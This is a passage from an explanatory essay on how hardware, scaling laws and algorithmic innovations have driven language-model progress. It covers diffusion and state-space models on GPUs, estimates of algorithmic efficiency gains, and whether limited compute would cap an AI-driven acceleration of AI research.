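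It is unknown whether capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware. Poor software can also make a chip look unsuitable. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) describes a recent language model whose published code ran the parts of the network one after another in a loop. The GPU was almost idle until the researchers replaced the loop with a routine that handles the parts together. If they had tested only the published code, they might have concluded that the model didn't suit GPUs.

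### Why specialised chips make departures dearer

A specialised chip speeds up some calculations much more than others. Google's first TPU, for instance, did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks as the processors of its time, according to *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025).

Suppose that a new method needs a tenth of the FLOP of the standard one and runs ten times as fast on a CPU. Then a manufacturer sells a chip that runs the standard method 30 times as fast as the CPU does but runs the new one no faster. The standard method is now three times as fast as the new one, despite needing ten times the FLOP. To catch up, the inventor of the new method would have to find a further threefold saving or pay for a new chip.

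Paying to develop a chip for a new method is hard to justify. Hooker notes that a chip makes money only if people keep using it for more than three years, so manufacturers prefer to design for calculations that will certainly still matter. Yazdanbakhsh points out that methods can change in weeks or months, while chips take years to develop.

A method that runs well on available hardware attracts more users, who write better tools for it, which make it run better still. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies this argument to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The feedback loop can make the transformer's dominance look inevitable when it is partly a matter of convenience, although that doesn't prove any alternative is better.

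Software also influences hardware. For example, manufacturers added low-precision arithmetic for neural networks, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) lists several research designs made specifically for transformers. Hooker predicted in 2020 that manufacturers would soon support some compression methods that chips then handled badly, and they have partly done so. But these changes help people run the dominant type of model more cheaply and do little for anyone who wants to replace it.

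Even transformers don't fit the chips perfectly. Chip designers devote much of the area to matrix multiplication, but transformers also need two smaller steps that keep their numbers in a usable range. *LENS* (2026) describes how designers must either give these steps their own circuits or accept delays, and proposes changing the transformer so it doesn't need them.

Researchers make faster progress when they specialise in methods that already run well on available hardware, as they did with neural networks on GPUs. Yazdanbakhsh therefore calls the hardware lottery double-edged, but worries that chips designed around transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion.

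### Text diffusion on today's chips

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a block of random or blank tokens and improves all of them together over several passes. Most diffusion models are still transformers, so they use the same matrix multiplications as ordinary language models.

Transformers suit GPUs very well during training because the chip can process all the tokens of a text at once, whereas earlier recurrent networks had to process them in order. But transformers usually generate text one token at a time, and the GPU then spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Diffusion language models work on many tokens at once, so the GPU does more computation each time it fetches data.

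Google DeepMind measured the effect by converting its Gemma 4 model to diffusion (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). DiffusionGemma works on a block of 256 tokens at once and finishes it in about 12 passes. Each pass takes only about 3.2 times as much GPU time as an ordinary single-token pass. On one Nvidia H100 GPU serving one user, a pass takes 0.01356 seconds in all and yields 19.74 finished tokens on average, so the model writes 19.74 ÷ 0.01356 ≈ 1,456 tokens a second.

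| | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one user | 1,456 | 204, or 303 with a speed-up called speculative decoding |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 69.1 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 73.2 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 77.1 |

The diffusion version is about five to seven times as fast as the ordinary model but clearly worse at the tasks. It also loses its speed advantage on a busy server, where the ordinary model can reuse the weights across requests. The ordinary model began to write more tokens in total at around 32 simultaneous requests, though that number might change because Google DeepMind had not yet tuned its diffusion software for such loads.

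Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?*, explain the pattern with a simple formula:

tokens per second = FLOP/s achieved ÷ FLOP per token

Diffusion raises both the FLOP/s a chip achieves and the FLOP needed per token. With one user, the ordinary model leaves the chip so idle that the gain in FLOP/s can outweigh the extra work per token. Once there are enough requests to keep the chip busy, that gain disappears and only the extra work remains. In tests of models with 7 to 8 billion weights on one GPU, an ordinary model was fastest in most settings, followed by a diffusion model that wrote in blocks and then one that reworked the whole text at every pass. An improved method of running the block model made it up to 3.1 times as fast, but it beat the ordinary model only up to two to four simultaneous requests.

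The crossover was at two to four requests in 2025 and about 32 in 2026. The two tests used different models and GPUs, so the comparison is loose, but much of the improvement probably came from better methods and code. In *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) argue that diffusion is "poised to win the 'hardware lottery' for inference". Kuleshov co-founded Inception, which sells a diffusion model, and so has an interest in the outcome. The group concedes that nobody has yet trained a diffusion model at the scale of the leading ordinary models. By some estimates, a diffusion model would need 16 times the training compute to predict text as well as an ordinary model, though later work has reduced the gap.

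A chip made for diffusion would test Hooker's thesis more directly. *NPU Design for Diffusion Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a design for one, called DART. On a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, DART generated 4.9 to 5.9 times as many tokens per second as Nvidia's A6000 GPU and, in some settings, about 23 times as many per joule. It also outperformed the H100 in almost all configurations. Diffusion could evidently run much better than it does on GPUs, but an ordinary model might gain just as much from a chip designed for it. Finding out which method is better would require comparing each on the chip that suits it best.

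### State-space models on today's chips

A state-space model updates a fixed-size summary of the text, whereas a transformer's record grows with every token. The fixed size reduces calculation and memory use for long texts, but GPUs run the update inefficiently. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that the update does about 2.5 operations per byte fetched from memory, while an H100 needs about 295 to reach full speed. By the roofline formula, this limits the update to less than 1 per cent of the chip's peak speed.

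The developers of the Mamba family of state-space models changed its design to make better use of GPUs. For Mamba-2, they simplified the state update so that GPUs could compute it by matrix multiplication during training, which made the model less able to represent patterns. One version of Mamba-3 does up to four times as much calculation for each token it generates. It still takes about as long per token, because the GPU had previously been idle for most of that time. It was also more accurate, and at 1.5 billion weights it beat a comparable transformer by 2.2 percentage points on average.

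The same change makes the model slower on other chips. In *The Hyperscale Lottery*, Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues (2026) modelled a small chip of the kind a phone or robot might use, which serves one user and has little idle capacity while it reads a prompt. Mamba-3 took 22 per cent longer than Mamba-2 at 880 million weights and 48 per cent longer at 15 million. The slowdown is greater for small models because the update makes up more of their work. They conclude that developers are shaping models for large data centres in ways that make them less suited to small devices.

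These estimates are for a hypothetical chip and compare models of equal size. Mamba-3 is more accurate, so a smaller version might match Mamba-2's quality and recover some of the lost time. Lahoti and colleagues also offer a simpler version of Mamba-3 without the extra calculation, which small devices could use. Developers can therefore probably avoid much of the estimated slowdown.

State-space models have come into use on GPUs. Several companies have built large models that combine transformer layers with layers from Mamba-2 or similar designs, and Lahoti and colleagues report that these hybrids match pure transformers while running much more efficiently. However, researchers had already adapted these state-space designs to matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

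## How much of AI progress comes from compute

Fichte and colleagues compared hardware with algorithms in SAT solving by running old programs on a new computer. The equivalent test for language models would be to train an old type of network with as much compute as a modern model uses, which would cost far too much. Researchers instead train small models and extrapolate, or look for trends in models that others have already trained. Both approaches rely on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its training compute.

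### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10 per cent has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it 25 per cent has a loss of 1.4. The scaling law is

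loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the lowest value any model can reach, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate A and the exponent α by training models of several sizes, and α determines how much a model improves with more compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a collection of web text. They set the floor at 1.9 and found that the loss was 1.9 + 86.2 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁹³, where C is the training compute in FLOP. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss above the floor by only 19 per cent, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the formula implies that the right token typically gets a probability of 0.9 per cent. If the formula holds for much larger runs, this rises to 3.4 per cent at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 6.9 per cent at 10²². With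 a floor of 1.9, a perfect model would reach 15 per cent.

Steady progress requires compute to grow exponentially. This applies to practical skills as well as to predicting text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and found that capability rose roughly with the logarithm of training compute.

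Better methods have the same effect as more compute, so researchers combine the two into one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same loss as the old one with a third of the compute, a model trained with it on 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and physical compute accounts for 59 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. This calculation, called the product model of hardware and software, assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one.

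### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. It has also estimated the contributions of faster chips, more chips and longer training runs to the growth in compute for leading models released since 2018.

| | Growth per year | Share of the growth (logarithmic) |
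|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 27 per cent |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 41 per cent |
| Length of the training run | 1.53-fold | 33 per cent |

Over five years at these rates, faster chips alone would raise training compute less than sixfold, and all three factors together would raise it about 640-fold. The growth rates are approximate, partly because developers do not publish all three numbers for every model. When Epoch AI looked at the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, the share of growth that came from using more chips rose from 40 to 48 per cent.

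Faster chips also cost more, so the first row isn't quite a measure of hardware progress. Cost data provide a second estimate. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020 while training compute has grown fivefold a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. By this measure, cheaper compute accounts for 22 per cent of the growth and higher spending for 78 per cent. By both estimates, better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute, and for a smaller share of AI progress as a whole.

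Counting FLOP may understate the gains from better chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Improvements in memory and bandwidth probably explain much of the difference. The gap may be smaller for training, which makes better use of a chip's arithmetic units than running finished models does.

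Longer training runs will probably stop adding to compute growth first. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that training a model for more than about nine months is not worthwhile. Leading developers would reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by buying even more chips.

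### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Nobody can measure algorithmic progress in language models as directly as training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated it in four steps:

1. They collected 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, with the size of each model, the amount of text used in training, and its loss on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text.
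2. They fitted a scaling law that predicts the loss from the model's size and the amount of text.
3. They let each weight and each token of training text count for more every year, as if better methods were making them more valuable, and found the rate of increase that best fitted the data.
4. They attributed this whole increase to better algorithms.

The result is the part of the improvement that model size and training text do not explain. It implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year and 22,000-fold over the whole period. The uncertainty range is 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Physical compute rose about ten million-fold over the same years, so it accounts for about 62 per cent of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for 38 per cent.

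A residual also includes the effects of anything the researchers left out, such as better training text. In the published data, models trained with more compute also tend to use better methods, so their effects are hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this might reduce the estimated gain to about a tenth of its size, or roughly 2,000-fold.

The assumption that algorithms improve at the same rate for large and small runs is even harder to check. Ho and Besiroglu's group also tried versions in which the exponents of the scaling law could change, so that a new method's benefit depended on the size of the run. These predicted the loss of models left out of the fit almost as well as the main version. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether methods improve steadily or whether a few methods have an advantage that grows with compute.

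A later estimate is higher but much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a formula in which a model's capability equals k times the logarithm of its training compute, plus a term for the quality of its algorithms. k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, and the quality term of leading models rose by 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about six, so better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying training compute about sixfold a year. But k varied widely between the Llama generations, and the resulting estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year. The formula also assumes that gains don't depend on scale, because Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this.

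### Testing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Better activation function (the step that lets a network learn more than simple sums) | 1.17-fold |
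| Better way to track the order of words | 1.44-fold |
| Normalisation (which keeps numbers in a usable range) done before each layer instead of after | 1.87-fold |
| Simpler form of normalisation | 1.09-fold |
| Better rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67-fold |
| Newer schedule for how fast the weights change during training | less than 1.05-fold |

Most of these gains are small, and they do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, the older transformer needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas the separate gains implied 3.55 times. An old component may work badly with newer ones, so putting one back into a modern model can make its replacement look more valuable than it was.

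They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. At this small scale, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold. Other studies suggest further gains of up to threefold from better training text, about 1.6-fold from better ways to split text into tokens, and twofold from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Multiplying all of these gives about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain.

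### Gains that grow with scale

These tests used tiny models, and the missing gain might appear only in large ones. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million weights and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. The loss above the floor was 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is compute. Extra compute helps the transformer more because its exponent is more negative.

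Consider a transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Its loss is 2.80 above the floor. For an LSTM to reach the same loss, 39.7 × C^(−0.067) has to equal 2.80, so C has to be about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The LSTM needs 15 times as much compute, and this ratio is the transformer's compute-equivalent gain. The same calculation for larger transformers gives these gains:

| Transformer's training compute | Loss above the floor | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Gain |
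|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 15-fold |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.47 | 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 220-fold |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.78 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200-fold |

The three rows show the same transformer trained with different amounts of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A researcher who compared leading models from different years and assumed the advantage was constant would conclude that algorithms were improving quickly, when developers were using the same invention at larger scales.

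A second scale-dependent innovation concerns how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any additional compute into bigger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase size and text in about equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained.

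With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens. Chinchilla scaling gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens. It reaches a loss that would take 3.7 times as much compute under Kaplan's rule. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the same formulas give a ratio of only about 1.2, so the error in Kaplan's rule hardly mattered until training runs became large.

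Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers brought 352-fold, rebalancing brought 3.7-fold, and everything else brought 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88 per cent of this total. (The table compares LSTMs with a fully modern transformer, so its last row already includes the rebalancing and most of the smaller improvements.)

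The total is much less certain than its precision suggests. The group extrapolated to training runs that used roughly 100,000 times more compute than the largest in its experiment, so a small error in an exponent produces a very large error in the total. The total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller, and about 36,000-fold if it were 25 per cent larger. Gundlach and colleagues' published abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the revised paper.

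The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years finding good settings for large transformers and hardly anyone has done so for large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that more tuning might narrow the gap. Their conclusion that two changes account for most of the gain is better supported, since it held in all of their sensitivity tests.

With these figures, the growth in effective compute from 2012 to 2023 divides roughly as follows:

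- Physical compute accounts for 62 per cent.
- The two scale-dependent innovations account for 28 per cent.
- Everything else, including whatever nobody has yet explained, accounts for about 11 per cent.

The first two shares are hard to separate. If developers had kept using LSTMs, ten million times more compute would have reduced the loss much less. If they had adopted transformers but kept their budgets small, the gain would have been tens of times instead of hundreds or thousands. Compute and these two innovations are partly complements. The residual method's 38 per cent share for algorithms therefore correctly describes what happened, but it is a poor guide to how much algorithms would have improved without more compute.

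Scale dependence also means that the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress measured against ordinary transformers is zero. A fast measured rate over the past decade therefore doesn't guarantee that next year's methods will be better than this year's.

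Small developers have gained much less than large ones from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total algorithmic gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. Small runs may also fail to reveal which new methods would work well at scale.

### What better methods do without more compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) studied whether restricting access to chips would stop AI progress. They sorted well-known innovations into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly with large amounts of compute. The first group includes better position tracking, normalisation and faster code for attention. The second includes the transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others.

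They then tested some of these innovations on small models of two sizes. The first group together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. Innovations from the second group made the smaller model worse and performed about as well as the standard method in the larger one. This fits the idea that the second group's benefits depend on scale, though neither model was large enough for these innovations to outperform the standard method.

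Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions would slow progress without stopping it. The 3.5-fold gain supports this, but it is a one-off gain from combining known methods and is weak evidence of how many more such methods remain to be found. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on weaker chips in 2.8 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of the 30.8 million used for a Llama model of similar quality. But one of V3's main methods was mixture of experts, which Sanderson and colleagues class as needing large-scale compute. V3 therefore suggests that a company with many chips can compete with one that has even more, but it is weaker evidence that a company with few chips can.

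The two groups disagree about mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a roughly twofold gain at any scale, whereas Sanderson and colleagues estimate about sevenfold and expect the largest benefits above 10²³ FLOP. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, scale-dependent innovations matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 88 per cent would imply. The studies agree better on the transformer. Sanderson and colleagues used results from the original transformer paper to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain, while Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives about 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets.

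### What counts as algorithmic progress

The figures discussed so far may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, starts from three estimates that seem to agree. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods made training about four times as efficient each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given quality about threefold a year. The post argues that this agreement is a coincidence, because the first two estimates are about training and the third is about inference.

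The post's author, who has no experience of training language models, divides progress into five kinds:

- Changes to the learning method itself. Apart from the transformer, these have probably brought less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.
- Methods that let models handle longer texts. These are important but hard to put a number on.
- Code tuned to particular chips. This has a ceiling, because no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip.
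- Better training data, including text written by paid experts or by larger models.
- Changes that don't make training more efficient but make models more useful, such as training them to follow instructions or to reason step by step.

The third kind can lead to double counting. Suppose a developer's training run uses 60 per cent of its chips' peak speed. The developer buys more chips, and the figure falls to 40 per cent because data moves between them too slowly. Engineers then rewrite the code and bring the figure back to 60 per cent. Someone inside the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But if an outsider has already counted the new chips at 60 per cent of peak speed, multiplying by 1.5 counts the same improvement twice.

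As a check, the post looks at nanochat, a small model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The post suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost might consist of sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuned code and eightfold from better data. If so, hardware explains 28 per cent of the fall on a logarithmic scale and data explains 33 per cent.

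Only the total is a measurement, and the split is the author's guess, consistent with that total. Still, the example shows that large savings are possible without a large training run, even if Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale tests might raise doubts about this. Those tests measured how well a model predicts ordinary web text, and better data should help much more on reasoning questions. So the 76-fold gain at small scale is probably an underestimate for practical skills.

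### The falling cost of a given score

Most users care more about the cost of an answer than about training compute. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold fall.

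The cost of reaching a given score fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7-fold to 10-fold for games. It fell 75-fold a year when a model had only just reached the score, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from needing fewer resources.

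Other problems make it hard to read the 13-fold rate as technical progress. A reader of their article pointed out that AI companies have been running at a loss, so customers may not pay the full cost. Developers may also tune models to well-known benchmarks, a concern in the full report, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Another reader expects the cost of finishing real work to fall more slowly because it includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking results.

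Hardware price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year, which explains only about 16 per cent of the 13-fold annual fall in prices on a logarithmic scale. *The Price of Progress* estimated that algorithms contribute a threefold gain a year. It looked only at openly available models, which many companies compete to offer at low prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The threefold and 13-fold figures come from studies with different methods and periods, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of competition.

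The price of reaching a given score falls over time, but the price of the best available score often does not. *The Price of Progress* mentions a record result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, for which OpenAI reportedly spent $3,000 just on running the model. This is partly because newer models reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that found these models to be as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain was equivalent to ten times the training compute, though it came with much higher inference costs. A study that counts only training compute would record this as an algorithmic gain, although part of it comes from the extra compute used to answer each question.

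The fall in inference costs may also depend on the growth of training compute. According to the forum post, inference gets cheaper mainly through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. A small model can then reach a score that used to require a big one, but only after someone has paid to train a better big model. If that is right, slower growth in training compute would eventually slow the fall in prices, even for users who don't use the largest models.

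## Compute as an input to research

Developers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them. Nobody can yet work out from theory how much a change to a language model will help, so researchers train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the results. The differences are often tiny. Under Gundlach and colleagues' scaling law, a method with a 1.17-fold compute-equivalent gain would lower a small transformer's loss from about 4.70 to 4.66. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of an identical model end with slightly different losses, and researchers may have to repeat each run several times to tell a real gain from chance. Many changes they try bring no gain. Some tests also have to be large, because the advantage of some methods grows with scale.

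### How much compute experiments take

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments, meaning every run that did not directly shape the weights of a public model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate alongside similar ratios for several Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

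The split between research and training compute depends heavily on how analysts define each. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute in 2024 for every three on training. Epoch AI's estimate implies nine dollars on research for every one on training. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since "training" in the press report could include runs that never led to a released model.

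Published innovations seem to need much less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, it adds up the FLOP used for every model in the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. A single Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could repeat them all in a little over a day.

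Nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP to develop because they do exactly the same arithmetic faster, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. The inventors of ZeRO, which spreads a model over many chips, used machines with a combined speed of about 50 H100s.

Among the other methods, the compute used per method grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than price-performance, so researchers were using more hardware as well as better hardware. If the trend continues, the median method of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. But about half of the catalogued methods used no more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100s.

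Barnett counts only experiments reported in the papers, which leaves out failed attempts, later large-scale tests and unpublished work at closed companies. The totals are therefore lower than the compute researchers actually used, though researchers might also have managed with less if they had had less. OpenAI's large experiment budget is compatible with innovations that each needed little compute if most of the budget goes to ideas that failed and to testing the few that worked at scale.

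### A formula for research output

How much extra researchers can do with the same chips depends on how well labour substitutes for compute. Economists describe this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is research output, here the pace at which algorithms improve.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
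- L is labour, meaning the amount of thinking that people or AI systems put into the research.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute, and 1 − γ is the weight of labour.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. When wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible uses σ per cent more compute per worker.
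- ρ (rho) carries the same information as σ and only makes the formula shorter. It is negative when σ is below 1.

The three simple models of output correspond to different values of σ. As σ approaches 0, output depends on the smaller of K and L. At σ = 1, output is the product K^γ × L^(1−γ). As σ grows without limit, output approaches a weighted sum of K and L. Compute and labour are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

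Let compute (K), labour (L) and the rate of progress (Y) all equal 1 today. Suppose that compute and labour have equal weights and that σ is 5/7 (about 0.71), so ρ is −0.4. If a company's labour rises a hundredfold while its compute stays fixed, the labour term falls from 1 to 100^(−0.4), or 0.158. The average of the compute and labour terms is then 0.579, and 0.579^(−2.5) is 3.9, so progress is only 3.9 times as fast.

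Adding labour raises output by less and less. A thousandfold increase raises output to 4.9. As L grows, its term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, so output cannot exceed 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) for any σ below 1, and it grows without limit as σ approaches 1. At σ = 1 the production function becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

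| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |

A small error in σ can thus change the ceiling enormously while barely changing the effect of the first hundredfold rise in labour. The ceiling is also proportional to compute, so a company that doubles its chips doubles its ceiling.

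### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so they looked at how much each company increased its compute per worker in response. If the relative price of compute halves and σ is 2.58, compute per worker rises sixfold and spending on compute per worker triples. If σ is 0, compute per worker stays the same and spending halves.

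*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. Its main estimate is 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. A second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's largest models, so it measures compute by the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate then falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

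The two versions disagree because a FLOP got cheaper while a large experiment got more expensive. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and so has the cost of an experiment at a fixed fraction of the size of the largest runs. The companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute over the whole period. Spending a larger share on something as it gets cheaper suggests that it substitutes for labour, whereas spending a larger share on it as it gets more expensive suggests that the company can't do without it.

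The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful, as they acknowledge. A different ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. When they calculated the price of compute another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold between substitutes and complements.

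Total compute is the right measure of research input if researchers can predict the results of large training runs from small ones, perhaps a thousandth of the size, and the choice of measure depends mostly on this. Scaling laws show that such predictions often work, but the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew so much with scale that small tests alone would have badly understated it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) surveyed the company's researchers on what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. Losing 30 per cent of their compute would therefore seem to hurt them about as much as losing 40 per cent of their colleagues, which suggests that compute is the somewhat scarcer input. This evidence is rough, because the questions were hypothetical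 and the researchers had an interest in keeping the agents.

### Whether fixed compute would stop a software-only acceleration

The elasticity matters most if AI systems take over AI research. Whitfill and Wu describe how progress might then speed up without new hardware. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers. If those researchers make the algorithms twice as efficient, the same chips can run 2,000, which may find the next improvement sooner. This is a software-only acceleration, and the extreme form is called a "software intelligence explosion".

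Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute would stop such an acceleration early. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research organisation that takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, reconstructs the argument and answers it. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments need compute.
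2. Compute and labour are complements, so if compute stays fixed, there is a ceiling on the pace of progress.
3. The ceiling is probably low. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, but a 2014 study found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and machinery in American manufacturing.
4. Ideas get harder to find, so once the pace nears the ceiling, progress slows down.

At an elasticity of 0.7, Epoch AI concluded, the acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

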